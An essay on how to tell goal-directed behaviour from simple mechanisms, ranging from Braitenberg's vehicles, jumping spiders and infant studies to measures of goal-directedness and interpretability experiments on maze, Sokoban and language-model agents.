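The best description of a behaviour needn't describe what produces it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculated whether paths through a simple simulated world were more likely to come from an agent with a goal or from a device that only responds to its inputs. They found that running in circles was more likely to come from a device, and heading straight for a particular area from an agent. These results match most people's intuitions, but a very simple device can also head straight for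 something.

### Purposeful-looking machines

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts with a light sensor and a motorised wheel on each side. Suppose each wheel's speed equals the reading of the sensor wired to it, and a lamp ahead and to the left makes the left sensor read 6 and the right sensor read 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart veers left and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg remarked that an observer would call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive.

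In another version, light slows the wheels, so that each wheel's speed is 10 minus the reading of the sensor on its own side. The left wheel runs at 4 and the right at 6. The cart turns towards the lamp, slows as it gets closer, and stops in front of it when both readings reach 10. Braitenberg called this love. He thought that people who watch a machine from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is, and that inventing such a machine is much easier than figuring out how an unfamiliar one works.

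A cart with a map and a stored location for the lamp could take the same path as the cart with crossed wires. We could tell them apart by switching the lamp off halfway. The cart with crossed wires would stop because both its light readings would fall to zero, while the cart with the map could carry on. This test relies on behaviour, but only someone who already had the two mechanisms in mind would know to try it.

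Scott Alexander applies the same kind of test to his laser-firing robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. In a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow things instead. It doesn't try to stop the person or correct for the lens, because its program contains nothing about lenses. Alexander considers the more careful description that the robot minimises whatever looks blue to its current visual system, except holograms. He rejects this as overfitting, because it only adds each failure to the description after it has happened.

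Richard Kennaway replied that the robot is a control system. On his account, the number of blue objects is the controlled variable, the reference value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. If the robot meets blue objects that lasers can't damage, it is still a control system, but it faces a disturbance it can't overcome. Kennaway compared it with a thermostat, which on a workbench seems only to flip a switch when its sensor gets warm or cold. We have to put the thermostat in a heated room to see that it keeps the temperature steady.

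Kennaway is right that we can't understand what a device does without considering its surroundings. But Alexander pointed out that the robot's program doesn't store the number zero or count blue objects. Changing how blue an object must look would affect which objects the robot shoots, but no setting would make it leave three blue objects standing. In McFarland's terms the robot is goal-seeking, and unlike a thermostat, it has no dial for setting its target.

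A commenter on the essay imagined a second robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. It would presumably fire at the hologram too, because its model would contain a blue cell there. Yet it represents the result of firing and uses that representation to choose what to do. The hologram case therefore shows that neither robot reliably reduces the amount of blue in the world, but someone would have to read their programs to tell which one represents an outcome.

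Reading the program may not reveal a goal either. Albantakis had complete knowledge of the evolved networks she called animats. In one environment, blocks fell from above, and an animat had to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes the behaviour of these animats perfectly. Albantakis found that more detailed accounts, such as that an animat works out a block's size and direction and then follows it or moves away, fit some cases but not every starting position or every animat.

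The networks had at most eight elements, and some needed only two between the sensors and the motors. Six of the 13 perfect strains had feedback connections. In a similar task, larger networks carried only about 0.6 bits of information about their surroundings beyond their current sensor readings, which is less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. Albantakis concludes that the animats seem to have intentions because of something in us rather than in them. Her full argument depends on integrated information theory, which is controversial, but the small size of the networks is reason enough to doubt that they represent much.

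Nobody selected the animats for how they dealt with blocks of size 2, so two animats with flawless records might treat such a block differently. We couldn't tell from their shared "goal" which one would catch it.

### The spider that takes the long way round

The detours of *Portia*, a jumping spider, are a harder case because nobody can read its program. Okasha attributes them to a simple rule about horizontal lines. Biologists had suspected a simple mechanism before. Hill argued in 1979 that a jumping spider with no straight path to its prey just heads for intermediate objects that bring it closer, as Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) explain in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*.

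Tarsitano and Jackson tested *Portia* on detours that this would not explain. From the top of a platform, a spider could see two routes made of bent metal rods, with a dead spider as a lure at the end of one. Once it climbed down, it could no longer see the lure. In some layouts it had to walk away from the lure and past the start of the wrong route. Many spiders chose neither route, but most of those that chose one chose correctly, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the six layouts.

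*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which the lures were removed after the spider had left its tower. Still, 251 spiders took the path that had led to prey, and only 15 took the path that had led to leaf pieces. Each spider was new to the apparatus and had only one trial, so it couldn't have learned the route by trial and error. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar result in 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders and interprets it as a plan of action held in working memory.

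In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson then tested whether spiders take a detour only when they need one. A long walkway always led to the prey, and sometimes a direct causeway across the water did too.

| What the spider saw from the tower | Started on the long walkway | Went towards the prey or leaves | Left by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey, with a causeway | 11 of 60 | 49 of 60 | Not counted among the 60 |
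| Prey, without a causeway | 38 of 60 | 22 of 60 | Not counted among the 60 |
| Leaf pieces, with a causeway | 0 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Leaf pieces, without a causeway | 0 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

These experiments make it unlikely that a rule applied to whatever the spider sees at each moment fully explains its detours. Something it retains from the tower must affect where it walks. But the spider could be using both a rule and a memory. While it is on the tower, a rule about horizontal lines might guide its eyes along the rods until it is looking at the start of the right route. It would then only have to remember that place. This memory would guide the first part of the walk, but it would represent the start of the route rather than the meal at the end.

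The evidence on this is mixed. Cross and Jackson found that spiders that reached the walkway generally just followed it, which is consistent with remembering where to begin. In the 1997 experiment, however, spiders that climbed the wrong pole were much more likely to give up, usually at the top, than spiders that climbed the right one, although neither group could see the lure from there. A spider that remembered only a pole would have no obvious reason to give up after climbing it. The spiders that gave up may also have remembered the direction of the prey and found that the next rod led the wrong way.

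One could test this by closing the chosen path while the spider climbs down the tower and opening a new path to the same place. A spider that represents where the prey is should take the new path, while one that remembers only a starting point should go to the old one.

Until someone does this, conclusions will depend heavily on background assumptions. Many biologists prefer to assume the simplest mechanism until the evidence rules it out. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recommends choosing the starting hypothesis from what we already know about the animal. It argues that we should expect complex cognition in *Portia* because jumping spiders have relatively large brain regions for learning and memory, and because *Portia* hunts other spiders, which behave in many different ways. Two biologists who start from different assumptions could therefore reasonably draw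 different conclusions from the same detour.

### Why people see goals everywhere

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two. These students knew they were watching shapes, but they still described the movements in terms of purposes.

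In *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys, say a ball rather than a teddy. After the toys were swapped, infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. They seem to have cared more about which toy the hand reached for than about how it moved.

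Infants needn't know anything about minds to attribute a goal to a movement. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants take an outcome to be a movement's goal if the movement is one of the best available ways of bringing it about. In an experiment that they and their colleagues published in 1995, one-year-olds watched a disc jump over a barrier to reach another disc. After the barrier disappeared, the infants looked longer when the disc made the same jump, now unnecessary, than when it went straight across.

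Inferring goals from efficient behaviour makes some mistakes almost inevitable, because it ignores the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Braitenberg's cart takes an efficient path to the lamp, so an observer would infer that the lamp is its goal. The observer would also attribute goals to McFarland's efficient animals, even if no represented outcome guided them.

But infants see goals only in some movements. Butterfill reports that they looked ahead to the target of a grasping hand but not of a mechanical claw. Three-month-olds showed signs of following the goal of someone else's reach only if they had first played in sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Woodward's infants were also right to see a goal in the hand's movement, since the hand belonged to someone reaching for a toy. So these experiments are better evidence that people identify goals from an early age than that they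 identify too many.

Biologists and philosophers have called the growth of a tadpole, the courtship display of a firefly and the regulation of body temperature goal-directed, although the mechanisms have little in common. Okasha suggests that scientists, like other people, may see goals in these processes because they all remind us of someone trying to do something.

According to Okasha, McFarland held that our belief that we and other people act towards goals is a delusion, programmed into us by natural selection. Selection could favour seeing too many purposes. If running from a rustle in the grass does an animal 1 unit of harm and ignoring a predator does it 100, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. An animal that followed this rule could be wrong about most rustles and still do better than one that ran less readily. Albantakis similarly argues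 that seeing a purpose can be useful even if the purpose isn't there, because something must have caused the behaviour. A fleeing antelope, for example, may mean that a lion is nearby.

This could explain why we see purposes in triangles, but it doesn't show that we are wrong about people. Selection favours beliefs that help us predict what others will do, and a belief can do that by being true. If people do represent outcomes and act on them, a tendency to look for goals would help us predict their behaviour. Because of the bias, though, our impression of purpose is weak evidence of a goal, and we need other evidence to settle the matter.

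### When naming a goal helps

A teleological description makes wrong predictions when it relies on two things occurring together and they stop doing so. While everything that looks blue to the robot is blue, we can predict its behaviour equally well from its supposed goal or from its program. Once the lens changes what looks blue, someone who believed in the goal would wrongly expect the robot to remove the lens or aim at objects that are really blue. The same person would be surprised by the robot watchman that sat on a dummy dock until its battery went flat.

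Such a description can do harm even when it predicts well, because people may take it for an explanation and stop looking for the mechanism. Saying that a spider went the long way round because "it wanted to get to the prey" leaves out what the spider looked at, what it remembered and what would have sent it the other way. We know something about these things only because biologists went on to build towers and walkways to test the spiders.

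Naming a goal works well for predicting behaviour in the conditions that evolution, learning or a designer shaped that behaviour for. It is especially useful when the mechanism is unknown or would take too long to work through. We can be confident that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur even if we cannot predict any of his moves. Daniel Dennett defends attributing beliefs and desires to animals partly because this leads to hypotheses that biologists can test.

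When a predator comes near its young, the piping plover, for example, moves away from them and acts as if it had a broken wing. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the plover wants to lead the intruder away, and Okasha notes that the display is highly sensitive to where the predator is and how it moves. Her hypothesis can be tested when an intruder stops following and turns back towards the young. If the plover is trying to lead the intruder away, it should stop limping off and do something to regain the intruder's attention. If it carries on in the same direction, the biologist should look for a simpler cue that sets off the display.

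## Measuring goal-directedness in artificial agents

In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started from this view and developed a formula for how much attributing goals helps, mainly with AI systems in mind. They therefore use "goal-directed" more loosely than McFarland, since a system can qualify without representing anything.

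Suppose a mouse can go left or right, both ways are equally open, and there is cheese on the right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. An observer could assume that the mouse picks a direction at random, or that it pursues the cheese. The second assumption has to allow for mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use a noisy version of it:

*probability of going right = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)*

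The number β sets how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, it goes right half of the time. When β is 0.69, it goes right 80 per cent of the time, and as β grows, it becomes almost certain to go right. Formulas of this kind describe the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so they assume as little as possible about how the mouse chooses. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is why the authors named their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

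*MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln p(D) − ln (1/n) ) ]*

Here *D* is the choice the mouse makes, *p(D)* is the probability the noisy formula gives that choice, and *n* is the number of options. *E* is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour, Σ sums over successive choices, and *max* means we use the β that predicts best. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If the mouse always goes right, a very large β predicts every choice with near certainty:

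*ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69*

If it goes right 80 per cent of the time, the best β is 0.69:

*(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19*

A mouse that makes one mistake in every five choices therefore scores almost three-quarters less than a perfect mouse. A mouse that goes right half of the time scores 0. With ten such choices in a row, a perfect mouse would score 6.9, because it has more opportunities to show its goal.

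A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that reaches it might just be going right. In the paper's version, the cheese is on the left 50% of the time, and a mouse that always went right would score 0 for pursuing the cheese.

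### What the score depends on

An observer who doesn't know what an agent is pursuing can try every utility function over a chosen set of outcomes and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. These functions could again include the trivial one that any behaviour maximises. If the agent's own actions count as outcomes, any agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the outcomes. They add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

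In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal beside a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes pushed it off course. Widening the goal from one square to as many as four lowered the agent's goal-directedness score for reaching it, because an agent could more easily get there by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

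The measure also can't easily separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects one outcome only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a bird's walk leads to a drink only by bringing it to the pond, the bird will score at least as high for being at the pond as for drinking.

Trade-offs also lower the score. Suppose a thirsty bird goes to the pond every morning unless there is a hawk, which happens one morning in five. The bird scores 0.19 if the utility function includes only drinking, the same as the mouse that makes random mistakes, and 0.69 if the function also includes the danger. A low score for drinking is therefore no evidence for McFarland's view that no representation of a drink guides the bird.

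### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to pursue it as any other. They worry that the mouse would then count as pursuing cheese, along with everything else it can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives a score of 0 whenever an agent's choices can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, which makes all behaviours equally directed at the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour gives no evidence of pursuit. It would be a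 problem only if the measure divided each score by the highest one possible.

The measure also handles a variation in which the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Both directions have the same utility, so the noisy formula gives each a probability of one half for every β, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, though, that the answer depends on how we describe the outcomes. If falling in from the left and falling in from the right count as different outcomes, and we try every utility function, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for falling in from the left.

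The measure does less well with what they call granularity. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only relief from hunger. If these always occur together, the mouse gets the same score for each. Experimenters could separate some of them, for example by offering cheese to a mouse that has just eaten. But as with the bird at the pond, some finer distinction will always remain untested, so the measure can compare proposed goals but can't identify the mouse's true goal.

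The measure is also hard to apply when several agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that decide at the same moment and each respond to the other's decision. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the probabilities no longer break down into the separate steps the method requires. If the mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can model such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could instead hold the second mouse's habits fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings. The resulting score is usable until the second mouse adapts, so the objection limits the measure but does not refute it.

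Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, since they say MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides. But a score can depend on our choice of variables without being a matter of opinion. Two people who choose the same variables should get the same score, just as two people who measure the distance to a town from the same place should get the same answer.

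The main limitation for the question of inner causes is that Braitenberg's cart with crossed wires could score as high for reaching a lamp as a cart with a map and a stored destination.

### Ability and effort

A low score can also mean that an agent is bad at what it is trying to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a language model's ability from its willingness to use that ability for a goal it has been given. Their "goal-directedness" is a measure of the second:

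*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)*

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would average 17 if it made full use of its abilities. If it averages 16, it scores 0.5. A weaker model that could average only 16 at its best would score 1 for the same result.

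The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful model should measure repeatedly and average the results. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block would typically be off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements would be off by about 0.2.

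In the first of four tasks, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In the second, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined all of these.

Everitt and colleagues measured what each model could do by testing the component skills separately. For instance, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size in the full task and chose the blocks that seemed best.

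Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

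The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of how readily each model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The researchers also found that confusion from longer texts didn't explain the drop in measuring.

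These models are now old, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often made up the environment's replies. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to current systems. The method also assumes that a model identifies how the component skills fit together, although the tested models appear to have nearly always done so, based on the logs.

A low score is harder to interpret. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way people and animals trade off an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. A model that measures each block only once may be trading accuracy against length, much as McFarland thought animals make trade-offs in everything they do. If so, calling the model "unwilling" is misleading, and the score would measure how much weight the stated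 goal has in the trade-off.

### Looking inside

An agent's behaviour doesn't show whether anything inside it represents its goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post, offers a definition closer to McFarland's, under which a system is mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal.

Researchers can examine a neural network more thoroughly than a brain. A network passes information through layers of simple units, and researchers can record or change each unit's activity, a number called its activation. To find out what the activations represent, they often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts something, such as a goal's location, from the activations alone.

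Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained such a classifier to detect goal-directedness itself. They suggest that behaviour is more goal-directed, in their loose sense, if it is nearly the best possible for sparse rewards, which an agent receives in only a few situations and so has to look ahead to reach. Their measure is a ratio:

*goal-directedness = probability of the behaviour if it came from pursuing sparse rewards / its probability if it came from pursuing rewards of any kind*

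If the two sources are equally common and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the behaviour came from pursuing sparse rewards, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

To apply this to a language model, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one random token per text. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. It also worked on models trained with a different set of problems, and it placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds. The training method therefore leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. But the experiment gives no reason to think that models with feedback on one token pursue goals any more than the others do, so the trace may have little to do with goals.

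Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because different systems could pursue the same goal with entirely different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to identify the task from the strengths of a network's connections. The classifier did no better than chance. However, the networks only sorted points into groups and didn't act on anything, so the failure is weak evidence about the goals of agents.

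They also argue that a goal may depend on the outside world. A mouse might have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. This is a good warning about how we label goals, but experimenters can test this by offering the mouse yellow wax. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain activity in mice tracked progress through a task, and infer that a mouse needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it. That may be so, but progress is always towards something, and the brain presumably has to distinguish one goal from another.

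### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. At each step, it received a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one of four directions.

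The model chose well in small, open grids and less well in large ones with many walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also tended to move towards keys that it didn't need. When the grid had no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Something other than the goal in the prompt was evidently affecting its choices, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

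The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the grid was harder to decode and the next move was easier. One probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing.

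The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one, which Arghal and colleagues take to suggest that the model was often acting sensibly on an imprecise map. That would be weak evidence on its own, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move could easily be right on a slightly different map. Consistent with this, the figure was 88 per cent in fairly open grids and 37 per cent in mazes with the most walls. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the single best decoded map.

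### Why a readable goal may not be in control

Even if we can decode a goal perfectly from a network's activations, it might have no effect on what the agent does, because later layers may never use that information. Similarly, a speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. On Lanz and McFarland's account, information that has no user is not a representation.

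A powerful enough probe could also calculate the best route itself from information about the walls and the goal, whether or not the network had done so. Researchers therefore compare large probes with small ones, and with probes given only the network's input.

Changing the activations is a more direct test, but it needs controls too, because a clumsy change can alter a network's behaviour simply by disrupting it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for edits to networks that predict how a situation will unfold. An edit should alter the chosen information without corrupting the rest, and it should produce the intended predicted course of events, not just a different first reading. Its effect should also differ from those of random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

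Arghal and colleagues tried such edits on the grid agent. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one grid to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, when done at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer. Where both grids called for the same move, copying had no effect in any of 144 cases, so it wasn't simply damaging the model.

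The model may have used the decoded map even where the interventions failed. If several layers hold the same information, changing one may leave enough copies to determine the move. The successful interventions are also hard to interpret, because they don't identify a state that both represents the goal and controls the choice. Replacing every layer's activity at the grid symbols is much like showing the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer is much like supplying a different answer.

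### Moving the cheese inside a network

Researchers had already redirected a simpler network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

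Across 5,000 mazes, three distances predicted the network's choice correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese mattered even when the path length was the same. The cheese seems to have attracted the network more strongly when it was close, rather like the cue in McFarland and Spier's rule for robots.

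About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the location of the cheese on a small internal grid. They replaced this activity with activity recorded in other mazes, then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The move changed 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels affected behaviour mostly through the cheese's location.

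They then raised one of 32,768 activations, at a location they chose. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked the cheese.

Editing the network's internal state is much closer to rewriting a bird's destination than a devaluation experiment is. Changing one internal state redirected a whole series of moves while the maze stayed the same. But the edit in effect changed where the network represented the cheese as being. A thirsty bird would also change course if we altered its memory of where the pond was, and it would still be looking for a drink. To change what the network was seeking, the experimenters would have had to make it seek, say, blue squares instead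 of cheese. The corner also continued to influence the network after the edit, so the represented location looks more like one strong influence among several than a criterion that organised everything the network did.

### Rewriting a plan

Later experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban examined the plan an agent uses to reach its goal. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

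Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. For each square of the board, they trained simple probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next enter it. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

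The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They edited the agent's activations to represent the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as the direction that led along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

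| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: probe-based edit | Agent walks the long way: random edit | Box goes the long way: probe-based edit | Box goes the long way: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some of the random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so a few successful edits alone would have been weak evidence. The large gap in the third layer is much more convincing. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. The probes also showed a new plan forming along that route, which is the kind of reorganisation the intervention test is meant to detect. The agent could also adapt to some unfamiliar conditions, such as walls that appeared or disappeared during a level.

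Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Individual channels represent pushing a box or moving in a particular direction, and activity at a square means the move will happen there. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes are possible, the stronger one suppresses the other.

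When the researchers erased what 59 of these route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. When they edited channels directly to make the agent move differently, they succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for edits based on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but had no causal effect. They also used their understanding of the mechanism to extend what the network could do. After they multiplied the strength of the connections that lengthen routes by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

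These networks clearly have outcome representations that affect their actions. Activity that represents a box moving right from a certain square occurs before the push and helps cause it. It is less clear that the final goal is represented in the same way. The networks represent the positions of the targets, but the tendency to build routes from boxes to targets seems to lie in the connections. The experimenters changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but didn't give it a different aim.

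In training, each step slightly reduced the network's reward, and the network tends to choose short routes. But it doesn't represent a preference for them, since the strength of a route's activity doesn't reflect the route's length. It usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. In McFarland's terms, the network was only goal-seeking with respect to short routes, even though it was planning with represented outcomes.

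### The newest edits to language models and robots

Language models have been harder to redirect by editing the internal activity that researchers can decode. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a probe that predicted how firmly an agent had settled on its next action from its internal activity as it reasoned. The correlation was 0.77, though a prediction based on length alone reached 0.64. The researchers then tried to control the action by pushing this activity in chosen directions, removing parts of it, or replacing it with activity from cases where the agent preferred a different action. None of these methods reliably produced the intended action. The researchers caution that the activity may still play a causal role, since other interventions might work.

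*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that failed to act on what they had correctly worked out. The correct belief was in the activations, but editing it did not change the action in either direction. The size of the gap varied, so the result may not hold for all language models or tasks. Still, it shows that a probe could mislead someone trying to predict an agent's next action.

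Robots that learn to follow instructions raise the same problem. Some of them form an internal forecast of the future before they move, which would be an obvious place to look for an outcome representation. In an exploratory test, *ManipScope* (2026) replaced the forecast in one run with that from another. The robot's planned movements changed, but this didn't show that it had adopted the other run's goal. Only two comparisons involved forecasts with clearly different target objects, and both began from the same arrangement. In those two, the swap shifted the planned movement's relative preference about 4 millimetres away from the new target.

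## Whether intentions cause actions

A person, unlike a rat or a robot, can tell us what they are trying to do. Suppose Ann walks from her desk to a café and, when asked why, says that she wanted a coffee and thought the café was open. On the usual account of action, an agent acts because it wants an outcome and believes that the action will bring it about. Ann needed both the desire and the belief, since she wouldn't have gone if she had thought the café was closed or if all she had wanted was sleep.

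The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who took part in the 1989 debate, understood an intention as a representation of a goal. On this view, an intention is a kind of outcome representation, so we can ask whether Ann's intention had any effect, just as we asked about the bird's representation of the pond.

This account is easy to abuse. If an animal climbs a tree, we can say that it wanted food and thought the top of the tree was edible, or that it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* points out that some pair of wants and beliefs will fit any action if we can invent a new pair each time. Bennett therefore ties beliefs to what the animal can sense, and assumes that its basic desires change slowly or in step with something we can observe, such as a large meal. An animal that has seen no smoke and felt no heat is unlikely to believe there is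 a fire. With these limits, wants and beliefs predict what the animal will do next, so we can discover that an attribution was wrong.

Attributing desires and beliefs to someone can predict their behaviour well without showing that those desires and beliefs caused it. Ann's desire and belief might have caused her to walk, or they might make sense of the walk without having caused it.

### Intentions as goads

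McFarland (1983) criticised this kind of explanation in *Intentions as goads*, a commentary on a paper in which Dennett encouraged biologists to describe animals in terms of beliefs and desires. A goad is a pointed stick for driving cattle, so the title suggests that an intention prods an animal into moving without showing it where to go. That would make an intention more like a trigger than a criterion for choosing actions.

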